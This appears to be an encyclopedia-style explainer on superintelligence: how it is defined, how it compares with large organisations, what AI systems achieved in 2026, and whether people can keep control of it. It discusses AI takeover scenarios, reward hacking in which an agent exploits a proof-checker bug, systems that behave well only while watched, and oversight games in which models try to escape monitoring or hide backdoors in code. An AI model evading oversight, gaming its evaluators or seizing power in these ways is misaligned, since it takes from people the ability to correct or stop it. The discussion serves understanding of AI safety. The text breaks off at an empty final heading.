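# Possible outcomes of superintelligence that outperforms large human organisations

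## What does it mean to outperform a large human organisation?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would do better than people at almost everything that depends on thinking. Researchers and philosophers have linked it to human extinction and permanent dictatorship, but also to cures for most diseases and a very large rise in wealth. How plausible each outcome is depends partly on how capable the system would be. Older definitions compare it with the cleverest individual, while a more demanding one compares it with a large organisation of experts.

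*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the demanding version of the definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Both levels require breadth, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, count as neither, even though each surpasses every human in its field. A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between the two levels.

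An ASI may consist of millions of copies of one program working in parallel, rather than a single machine. In collective ASI, many AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) together outperform large human organisations, even if no single agent does.

### The threshold

Genewein and colleagues make the definition concrete by comparing an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. The ASI must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. Fixing the date at 2010 stops the human standard from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, a group could first build an ASI and then let it solve the problem, which ten years with 2010 technology is too little to allow.

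Over ten years, 20,000 experts, which is near the low end, would put in 200,000 person-years, as much as 5,000 people working forty-year careers. An ASI would have to surpass their result within one year, a rate of nearly 550 person-years of expert work per day. If the problem were to write a complete operating system and prove mathematically that no attacker can break into it, the ASI would have to outperform something like an entire research field with no other duties. A group of 200,000 experts could not do the same job in one year, because much of the work in year seven builds on results from year six.

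This standard is stricter than outperforming the best individual, because a system must outperform the best team as well. The DeepMind researchers use "collective" to mean the best that a group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) sets a lower standard, requiring only an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A machine could meet that standard, outperforming every individual physicist and engineer, and still be less capable than an aircraft manufacturer.

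Nobody can run the DeepMind comparison, since the perfectly coordinated group does not exist. The bar therefore gives an order of magnitude and cannot serve as an exam. Behind it stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the expected reward of agent π in task μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. No computer can calculate the sum exactly, but Genewein and colleagues use it conceptually, to describe intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are regions some distance apart that don't need sharp borders.

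### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of exceeding human intellect, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence solves problems that people cannot solve in practice, much as people solve problems that other animals cannot. Each form could eventually build the other two, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things.

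Bostrom also set a high threshold for collective superintelligence. His definition, given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires a system to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many general domains, so existing companies do not qualify.

Whether more minds can substitute for better ones is disputed. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably could not. Genewein and colleagues, however, find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to ASI. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the second also assumes greater speed, and a fast mind can try many more ideas. But "virtually all tasks" includes those that depend on a single insight,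 and a collective that never found the insight would not meet that standard, however large it was.

### What organisations gain and what they lose

An organisation can do more than its best member because it divides the work among many people, who work at the same time and specialise. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, no matter how good his library was.

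Both gains depend on communication, and people communicate slowly. Speech carries roughly 35 to 40 bits per second across languages, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain produces words. An expert who talked without pause for a forty-hour week would convey about 0.7 megabytes, less than many phone photos contain. The number of possible conversations also grows faster than the number of staff. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 and an organisation of 20,000 has almost 200 million.

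Large organisations usually coordinate their workers through a hierarchy. If each manager has ten subordinates, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers, and each worker reports to one manager. Detail is lost on the way up because each layer summarises for the one above. The forum post *The UFAI among us* says that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Google, which has 200,000 employees, 30,000 middle managers and a chief executive who sees the company through filtered reports. Employees also have their own aims, which may differ from the organisation's. Economists call this the principal-agent problem.

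The size of these losses is difficult to establish. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. An experimenter who works on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments needed a sheet and a few wires, while later ones needed several flawless layers in exact alignment. The estimate rests on the commenter's own count, and both explanations fit it. Better coordination would reverse only the part of the decline caused by poor organisation.

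### What changes when the staff is digital

Most of these losses come from the limits of human bodies and brains. An AI system is a program with a memory state, and Genewein and colleagues list several resulting advantages that grow with computing power.

The first advantage of an AI organisation is that it can copy its workers, which removes the need for most recruitment and training. A firm with one excellent AI engineer can have as many as its computers can run, each with the same skills and experience. Patel adds that whole teams that have worked well together could be copied too. He also expects copies to pursue the same goal, which would largely remove the principal-agent problem inside the firm. The problem would still arise between an AI chief executive who knows everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing about it.

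Faster processing helps with work that has to happen in sequence, where extra staff make little difference. Memory affects how much hierarchy an organisation needs, because a manager who could take in several books in seconds, as current language models can, needs fewer summaries and so fewer layers of management. An AGI chief executive might even be able to talk to every employee. Identical systems can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their internal settings, which replaces much of the teaching that people need to pass on a skill such as surgery.

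Patel gives his picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and experiments with teams of language models give some reason for caution. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divided the information needed for a task among several agents and compared their success rate with that of one agent that had all of it. Teams of two lost 15 to 49 per cent of the single agent's performance, and teams of fifty lost 80 to 100 per cent on the harder tasks. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build web applications. Each agent used the least text when there were about eight, and beyond that coordination offset the savings. They tested only one model, and this result measures text use, not the quality of the software.

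Other studies have also found coordination problems in teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that communication overhead grew faster than team size in teams of up to nine agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found that working together put language models at a disadvantage even on problems that each could handle alone, and that the disadvantage was greater for the stronger model. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), self-organising teams had problems also seen in computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same work and slow members delaying the rest.

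These results are evidence against the assumption that enough agents automatically add up to a collective ASI, but weaker evidence about what a well-designed collective could do. One agent can handle the whole task in *Silo-Bench*, so a team can at best match it, whereas people form organisations for tasks that no single person can handle. Agents that exchange written messages also share the human bottleneck of communicating through language. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* names the direct exchange of internal states as a possible way around this. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far copies of one model can achieve what a group of diverse specialists can.

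### Companies and states as a precedent

People have lived for centuries with entities that outperform any individual. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers List and Pettit argued that companies, churches and states are genuine agents over and above their members. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for agency: an agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. A firm can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians does not, and neither do workers on strike, who coordinate but remain separate agents.

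A group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product, which requires it to be both safe and profitable. The first director thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but not profitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but not safe. Two of the three think it is safe and two think it is profitable, so a board that reasons consistently from these majority views will launch the product, even though only the first director supports doing so.

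List concludes that group agents are in effect artificial intelligences whose hardware is social. Group agents and autonomous AI systems can both leave what philosophers call responsibility gaps. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

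Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that bureaucracies and markets, like machines, reduce the world to narrow inputs (forms, prices, bits) and produce results that outsiders often cannot explain. Societies control them through repeated audit, probation, supervision and removal rather than a single test before first use, and Danzig recommends something similar for AI. However, Danzig's premise that machine learning finds correlations and leaves conceptual thought to people no longer describes systems that produce the new mathematical proofs Genewein and colleagues list.

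Organisations show that people can benefit from agents more capable than themselves and keep them within limits, though often badly. But those limits depend on features of organisations that AI systems do not share. An organisation needs people to act, and these people can refuse an order, resign or inform a newspaper. List points out that AI systems do not require human participation in this way. Companies also operate at roughly human speed and cannot duplicate themselves. Danzig himself stresses that controls on bureaucracies and markets developed alongside them over centuries, and that AI will leave much less time.

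A more basic objection is that the idea of a superintelligent agent is itself a mistake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* traces the idea to 1990s science fiction about machines that develop interests of their own. This criticism applies more to some of the outcomes than to the definition. The DeepMind threshold concerns performance, so a system with no interests of its own could reach it as a tool of whoever commands it.

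### Three conditions that separate the outcomes

The same ASI could end most infectious disease or keep a dictator in power. Which of many outcomes like these occurs depends heavily on three conditions besides its capability.

Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever it would otherwise do. It differs from alignment, which means that the system's goals match what some person or group intends, or what some standard requires. An ASI outside human control might still treat people well if its goals were good, but people could not correct or stop it if its goals were bad. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes.

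Distribution of capability refers to how many actors command ASI and how equal their systems are. It ranges from a singleton to a multipolar world. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world, with no effective rival, and could be a government or an AI system. In a multipolar world, several actors or systems hold comparable ASI. Even if people control AI, power concentration can occur, where a very small group gains unchecked power by commanding it. Wide distribution carries the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power.

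Speed here means how quickly ASI follows AGI and then affects society. The transition could be fast if AI systems improve their successors in a self-reinforcing loop. Speed matters mostly because errors take time to notice and repair. A fast transition increases the chance of lock-in, in which the world enters a state, good or bad, that is practically impossible to reverse.

The table shows the outcome each combination tends to produce, but the intentions of the people or systems in command can change any of these outcomes.

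| Do people control it? | Who holds ASI? | Fast transition | Slow transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One system, or several acting together | AI takeover with little warning | AI takeover, unless early failures prompt people to regain control |
| No | Rival AI systems | Conflict or bargains between AI systems, with people as bystanders | The same danger, with more time for states to intervene |
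| Yes | A very small group | Power concentration and early lock-in; wide benefits only if the group shares them | Power concentration that courts, voters or other states may still check |
| Yes | Many actors | Arms races and a higher risk of war | Broad gains if institutions adapt, gradual disempowerment if they do not |

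## What could such a system do, and what would still limit it?

An ASI would run on computers, and its output would be data, such as designs, messages, payments and instructions to machines. It would gain power only when people or equipment acted on that output. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named six kinds of work in which a large lead would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. Some of these need a lot of outside cooperation and others almost none, which affects how quickly an ASI could turn a lead in thinking into other advantages.

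### From thinking to power

Research is the broadest route, because a discovery in one field often makes work in others easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that AI systems could spend the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes researching a single problem, or master many fields and carry ideas between them. They estimate that laboratory experiments would have taken 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one, although its predictions leave out details that matter for drugs.

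Engineering turns discoveries into goods, weapons and more computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to direct human workers at first and robots later, until factories can build more factories with hardly any human labour. In their toy calculation, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, or about sixteenfold in a decade.

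Cyber operations need the least cooperation, because a program that breaks into other computers can obtain money, secrets and computing power without anyone's consent. Persuasion works through people who already hold some power. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI politician might talk to almost literally every voter, which no human campaign can do. Voters could still ignore the message or check it with friends and other AI systems, so better arguments may not win proportionally more agreement.

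Strategy means choosing and combining these routes against opponents who respond. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves after four world-class players made suggestions. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to illustrate that skill can outweigh numbers. The example favours skill, though, because both sides see the whole board and voting is a poor way to make a plan. A general or a finance minister acts on partial and sometimes false information, and better reasoning makes up for only some of that.

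Management would let an AI system do all of this at the scale of an organisation, with digital staff's advantages in copying and communication. Management also requires authority, because someone has to open bank accounts, sign contracts and follow instructions. A system that a company or government put in charge would have that authority from the start. One that acted against its owners would have to get it by fraud, payment or persuasion.

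### What AI systems did in 2026

Several results from 2026 match or exceed the output of teams of specialists. The clearest come from formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

The largest project formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American notes that some estimates are closer to 10,000 pages. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days, at about 600 pages a day. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines of code, dealt with 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments and produced one new result in group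 theory. People also contributed a good deal. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors and includes the plan they gave the agents at the start.

A second team's work shows how fast this field moved. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reported on 3 September that a Tsinghua-led team's system had formalised four theorems on the way to the same classification in seven months, including one that had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalise. A team member said the full classification was still very far off, but Axiom released it less than eight weeks later.

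Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to formalise a proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has £1 million over five years for a related project, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the work about the theorem, which experts already trusted, but learn a great deal about what machines can now formalise. His own project also includes a guide to the modern proof for human readers, and he doubts Anthropic will write one.

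The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported the first success, against a small and weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders would be harder to enter, but the test did not measure how much harder.

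Unlike most work, these tasks have a quick and reliable test of success. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and an attacker reaches the target or doesn't, so agents can try many approaches and keep what works. A treaty or a corporate strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people disagree about why. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and say that AI progress may stall without fast, general feedback on work too advanced for people to judge.

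Other results from 2026 go beyond rewriting known proofs. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two problems in the physics of black holes. This is a company's list of successes and gives no failure rate, but the range of subjects suggests that the ability is not confined to mathematics. AI systems now perform at the scale of an organisation on some tasks, but the definition of ASI requires them to do so on virtually all tasks.

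### Do many human-level agents add up to ASI?

In November 2026 Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents running a newer model, one leading 999 helpers. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first project, with a third of the output and no researcher steering them. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. The model, tools and starting material all changed along with the number of agents, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using more agents.

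Getting so many agents to cooperate took engineering. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project. This was fixed by moving them to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on others. When 100 agents shared one computer, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the runs. The later team therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine and set up a common database where the agents claimed tasks and left notes.

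This qualifies the earlier experiments in which teams of agents lost much of their ability as they grew. Shared records and a clear hierarchy can recover part of the loss when the work splits into pieces that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Many relationships in a ministry or a research field are of the second kind.

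Adding workers also cannot remove the need to do some steps before others. For the last of its four theorems, the Tsinghua system built a network of 30,298 mathematical statements, with a longest dependency chain of 458 layers. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those beneath it, even an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one. Han reports that, in practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times faster. Agents that follow a known proof can sometimes avoid the wait by assuming an intermediate result and proving it later. This is less reliable in new research, because nobody knows beforehand which intermediate results are true.

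Another possible limit is what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human ideas but not form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier exists, a million copies might all be stuck at the same point. Genewein and colleagues think a collective might still reach ASI through speed and numbers.

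MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as capable as human experts. If that population grew 25-fold a year, the rate they infer from current trends, it would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months. It would probably count as superhuman at formalisation, software and other work that is easy to divide, but adding researchers may help much less when the work depends on a single insight.

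### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that AI would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. The ten years would begin soon after AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined. They assume there is no agreement to slow AI development.

Their model relates the growth rate of technology, g, to research effort S and the existing level of technology A:

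g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number raises the growth rate by only about 68 per cent. The exponent β is 2.4, because people find the easy ideas first. When human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, technology improves at a steady 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.

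To fit a century of progress into a decade, progress must be ten times as fast. If the rate of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start, then grow by 40 per cent a year to offset the increasing difficulty. Over ten years, that multiplies effort by 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600. If effort grows smoothly instead, it has to double about every year, increasing about a thousandfold over the decade.

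The supply of AI effort could be far greater. Even in the conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort rises fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade. In the model, this increase produces more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort rises 25-fold a year.

Research needs laboratories and experiments as well as thought, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario. They also expect AI researchers to reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put enormous effort into choosing the rest.

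A more serious difficulty appears in one of their footnotes, which credits the economist Phil Trammell. If each extra researcher adds less than the last, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, ten million times the effort yields growth of 19.6 per cent a year. That is not far above the 15 per cent that this version needs, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would reduce it further. They accept that the case is then no longer clear. It is hard to tell from the historical record which of the two curves is right, because the number of researchers has risen only about twentyfold since 1930 and the forecast extends to a factor of ten million.

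The estimate is also an average over all technology, so it does not by itself predict any particular benefit. It could come true through advances in mathematics, software and computational biology even if medicine made no progress.

### How slow steps limit fast thinking

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives the effect of a bottleneck on one project. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project becomes S times faster:

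S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of analysis and one year of waiting for experiments. If AI does the analysis a hundred times faster, that part takes about 33 days, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project would then be about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast analysis would make it only ten times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
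|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, shrinking the slow part therefore speeds up a project more than even faster thinking does. Raising p from 90 to 99 per cent in this example makes the project about 50 times faster overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect measures that shrink the slow part, such as simulations and better-chosen experiments. How much these can help differs by field. A software company can test most of its product on computers, but a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

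Construction times and material shortages could also limit such a system. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai, an extreme case, took ten months. They calculate that increasing the world's energy use 100-fold with solar panels would require about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated resources. They expect better mining or substitutes to close the gap, but these would take time to develop and build.

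Some limits apply to any intelligence, however good its equipment. Genewein and colleagues first note that no signal travels faster than light and that computation uses energy. Unpredictability is probably a more important limit in practice. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors keep growing. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

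Greater computing power can also bring only small gains. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. This is a worst case, and approximate methods often do far better. There are also questions that no program can answer in every case, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits rule out an all-powerful ASI but do not settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

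### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the bottleneck argument from laboratories to society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades. People today are far more powerful than people in the Stone Age, though their brains are much the same. The difference comes from tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions, so a system that had only more intelligence would lack most of what makes people powerful.

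On this view, a new method has little effect until someone turns it into a useful product and organisations then change how they work. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but large gains in productivity came only decades later, after they had redesigned their plants around the motors. Much of the knowledge that organisations need comes from using a technology in real conditions, where mistakes have serious consequences. A careful society therefore allows more dangerous uses more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

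The pandemic provides an example of an institutional delay that faster research would not have shortened. The US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

One reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can do part of the work of adoption itself. A capable AI agent could rewrite a company's software, train its staff or use the programs they already use. Cost would also be less of an obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

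Competition is another reason to expect faster change. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country waived its building permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon contain most of the world's industry, and other countries would be under strong pressure to do the same. This argument is more convincing for factories and weapons than for medicine or courts, where a country gains less from ignoring its own safeguards.

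The disagreement is partly about what to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use AI tools, and who become more capable as the tools improve. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with experts who have only the technology of 2010. A system could outperform those experts while people with good AI tools still added something to its work, in which case both sides would be partly right.

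The argument that slow adoption would limit such a system is weakest where nobody has to adopt anything. Unlike a new treatment, which a hospital must approve before patients benefit, an intrusion into a company's network does not need the company's approval. Defending against intrusions, however, depends on thousands of organisations installing updates. A developer can also use its own system internally, for research or for influence, long before the public has access to it.

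## Can people stay in control of it?

Control comes in degrees. At one end, people decide each step and the system carries it out, as engineers use calculation software today. People could instead set goals and let the system make the plans, but require approval before it does anything important. They could also hand over the decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. At the other end, they can no longer take them back because they have lost the legal authority, the technical means or the skills to manage without the system.

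If people directed an ASI in detail, it could work only at human speed, which would waste most of what it can do. Giving people a veto instead would let it do more, but they would stay in control only if they had time to use the veto. A manager who has to rule on 500 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and will in practice approve whatever looks normal, so the system effectively makes the decisions.

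It is even harder to tell whether people could still take decisions back from AI, because the loss of that ability can go undetected until someone tries to use it. A hospital can test this by switching its system off for a day and relying on its staff, but a government that had handed over its electricity grid could not do so as easily. People might also choose to depend on AI gradually, without noticing when they could no longer do without it.

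### Control and alignment

Alignment, unlike control, concerns the system's own goals, and what it means depends on whose intentions count. Suppose a drug company asks an ASI to raise sales of a painkiller, and the system discovers the drug is addictive. A system aligned with the operator's intent would conceal this if the company wanted it to. One aligned with broader values, such as the welfare of everyone it affects, would refuse to conceal it.

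A system that refuses an order is still under human control if it lets people switch it off or retrain it. People lose control when it can prevent them from doing so. Aligned and misaligned systems can therefore each be under human control or outside it, and each of these four combinations permits different outcomes.

| The system's goals match | People can correct or stop it | People cannot correct or stop it |
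|---|---|---|
| Its operator's intentions | Whatever the operator wants, from cures to oppression | The operator's original wishes, even after the operator regrets them |
| Broader values | Wide benefits, unless an operator retrains the system for worse ends | Possibly a good world, but with any mistake in the values locked in |
| Neither | Costly errors that people can find and repair | AI takeover |

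Control matters most when alignment has failed, because it lets people correct the mistake. It does not protect against the people who exercise it, such as a ruler with an obedient ASI. Giving the ASI broader values would reduce that danger, but someone has to choose those values, and they may choose badly. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and an ASI that had permanently adopted the prevailing morality of that year would still be enforcing that morality today.

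People can test their control of a system, at least roughly, by ordering it to stop. Alignment is harder to test, because a system with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people are watching and could still switch it off. A successful shutdown drill shows only that the system stops when stopping barely interferes with its goals.

### Why supervision weakens as the gap grows

Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour would need about 21 working years to get through the code that formalises the classification of finite simple groups. The proof checker Lean checks the steps, so people only need to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend. An economic plan from an ASI would have no such checker, so people would have to judge reasoning that a large organisation of experts could not have produced.

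Feedback would also be slow compared with the work. An ASI at the threshold described earlier does nearly 550 person-years of expert work a day, so a board that met once a month would have about 16,500 person-years of work to review at each meeting. If a policy took five years to show its effects, the system would do about a million more person-years of work before anyone learned whether the policy was a mistake.

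Competition makes both problems worse. If an AI system needs one minute to make a decision and a person needs an hour to approve it, a company that drops the approval can act 61 times as fast. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar pressure on states, where those that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, while those that resist tend to lose influence. They think this pressure could override attempts to slow AI down, whatever the effect on human welfare. Competitive pressure is weaker where customers or courts punish errors heavily, as they would if a bank lost its depositors' money.

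### The evaluation problem

Training an AI system requires some way to score what it does. Scoring becomes very hard once the work is better than any human's, because people can no longer compare it with a human solution and can't read enough of it to judge it directly. Genewein and colleagues add that the scores would have to cover general intelligence rather than a list of separate tasks.

An automated evaluator mostly checks for behaviour that its designers anticipated. A system under strong pressure to score well will try many other behaviours, and some will raise the score without accomplishing the task. This is called reward hacking. Genewein and colleagues expect it to keep happening, because evaluating advanced AI takes a lot of complicated software, some of which will contain errors.

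One proposal is to automate the creation of tests, for instance by having one system set problems for another. Another is to score systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are hard to fake but give sparse and slow feedback. Neither ensures that the system remains safe as it improves.

The difficulty of evaluating AI would protect people if it prevented developers from building superintelligence. It would be more dangerous if developers learned to evaluate capability but not safety. This could easily happen, because a capability test only has to check the result, such as whether a program runs faster, while a safety test also has to establish how the system got the result and what it would do in situations the test did not include.

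Genewein and colleagues report an encouraging experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found an error in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Several other agents then objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The experimenters thought the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in a person.

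### How well do weaker systems supervise stronger ones?

In scalable oversight, less capable AI systems help people supervise more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how often it succeeds. They had language models play games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to keep oversight intact and the other, the "Houdini", tries to defeat it. After playing many pairs of models against each other, they gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess:

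P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9 per cent of games. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They used the comparison to estimate how well oversight would work when the supervised system's general ability is 400 points above its overseer's.

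| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but it is barely above chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Debate, greater capability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

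The estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time all work only 51 per cent of the time. Splitting a gap in ability into smaller steps therefore helps only when the task favours the supervisor. If Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9 to 6 per cent. If the task gives Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the same split raises the chance from 50 to 58 per cent. Developers might gain more from designing work that is easy to check than from adding layers of supervisors.

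Engels and colleagues also calculate how long people would stay in control if they had to repeat the process at regular intervals and a single failure ended their control permanently. With one attempt a year and a 10 per cent risk of failure each time, the chance of still being in control falls to 50 per cent after 6.6 years. With a 1 per cent risk, this takes 69 years. The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk might fall if people learn from near misses, or rise if the systems improve faster than their supervisors.

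The success rates come from simple games in which the researchers instructed the models to act as opponents, so they are weak evidence about how often oversight of a real ASI would fail. The finding that success depends heavily on the type of task is more likely to hold.

### What AI agents did in 2026

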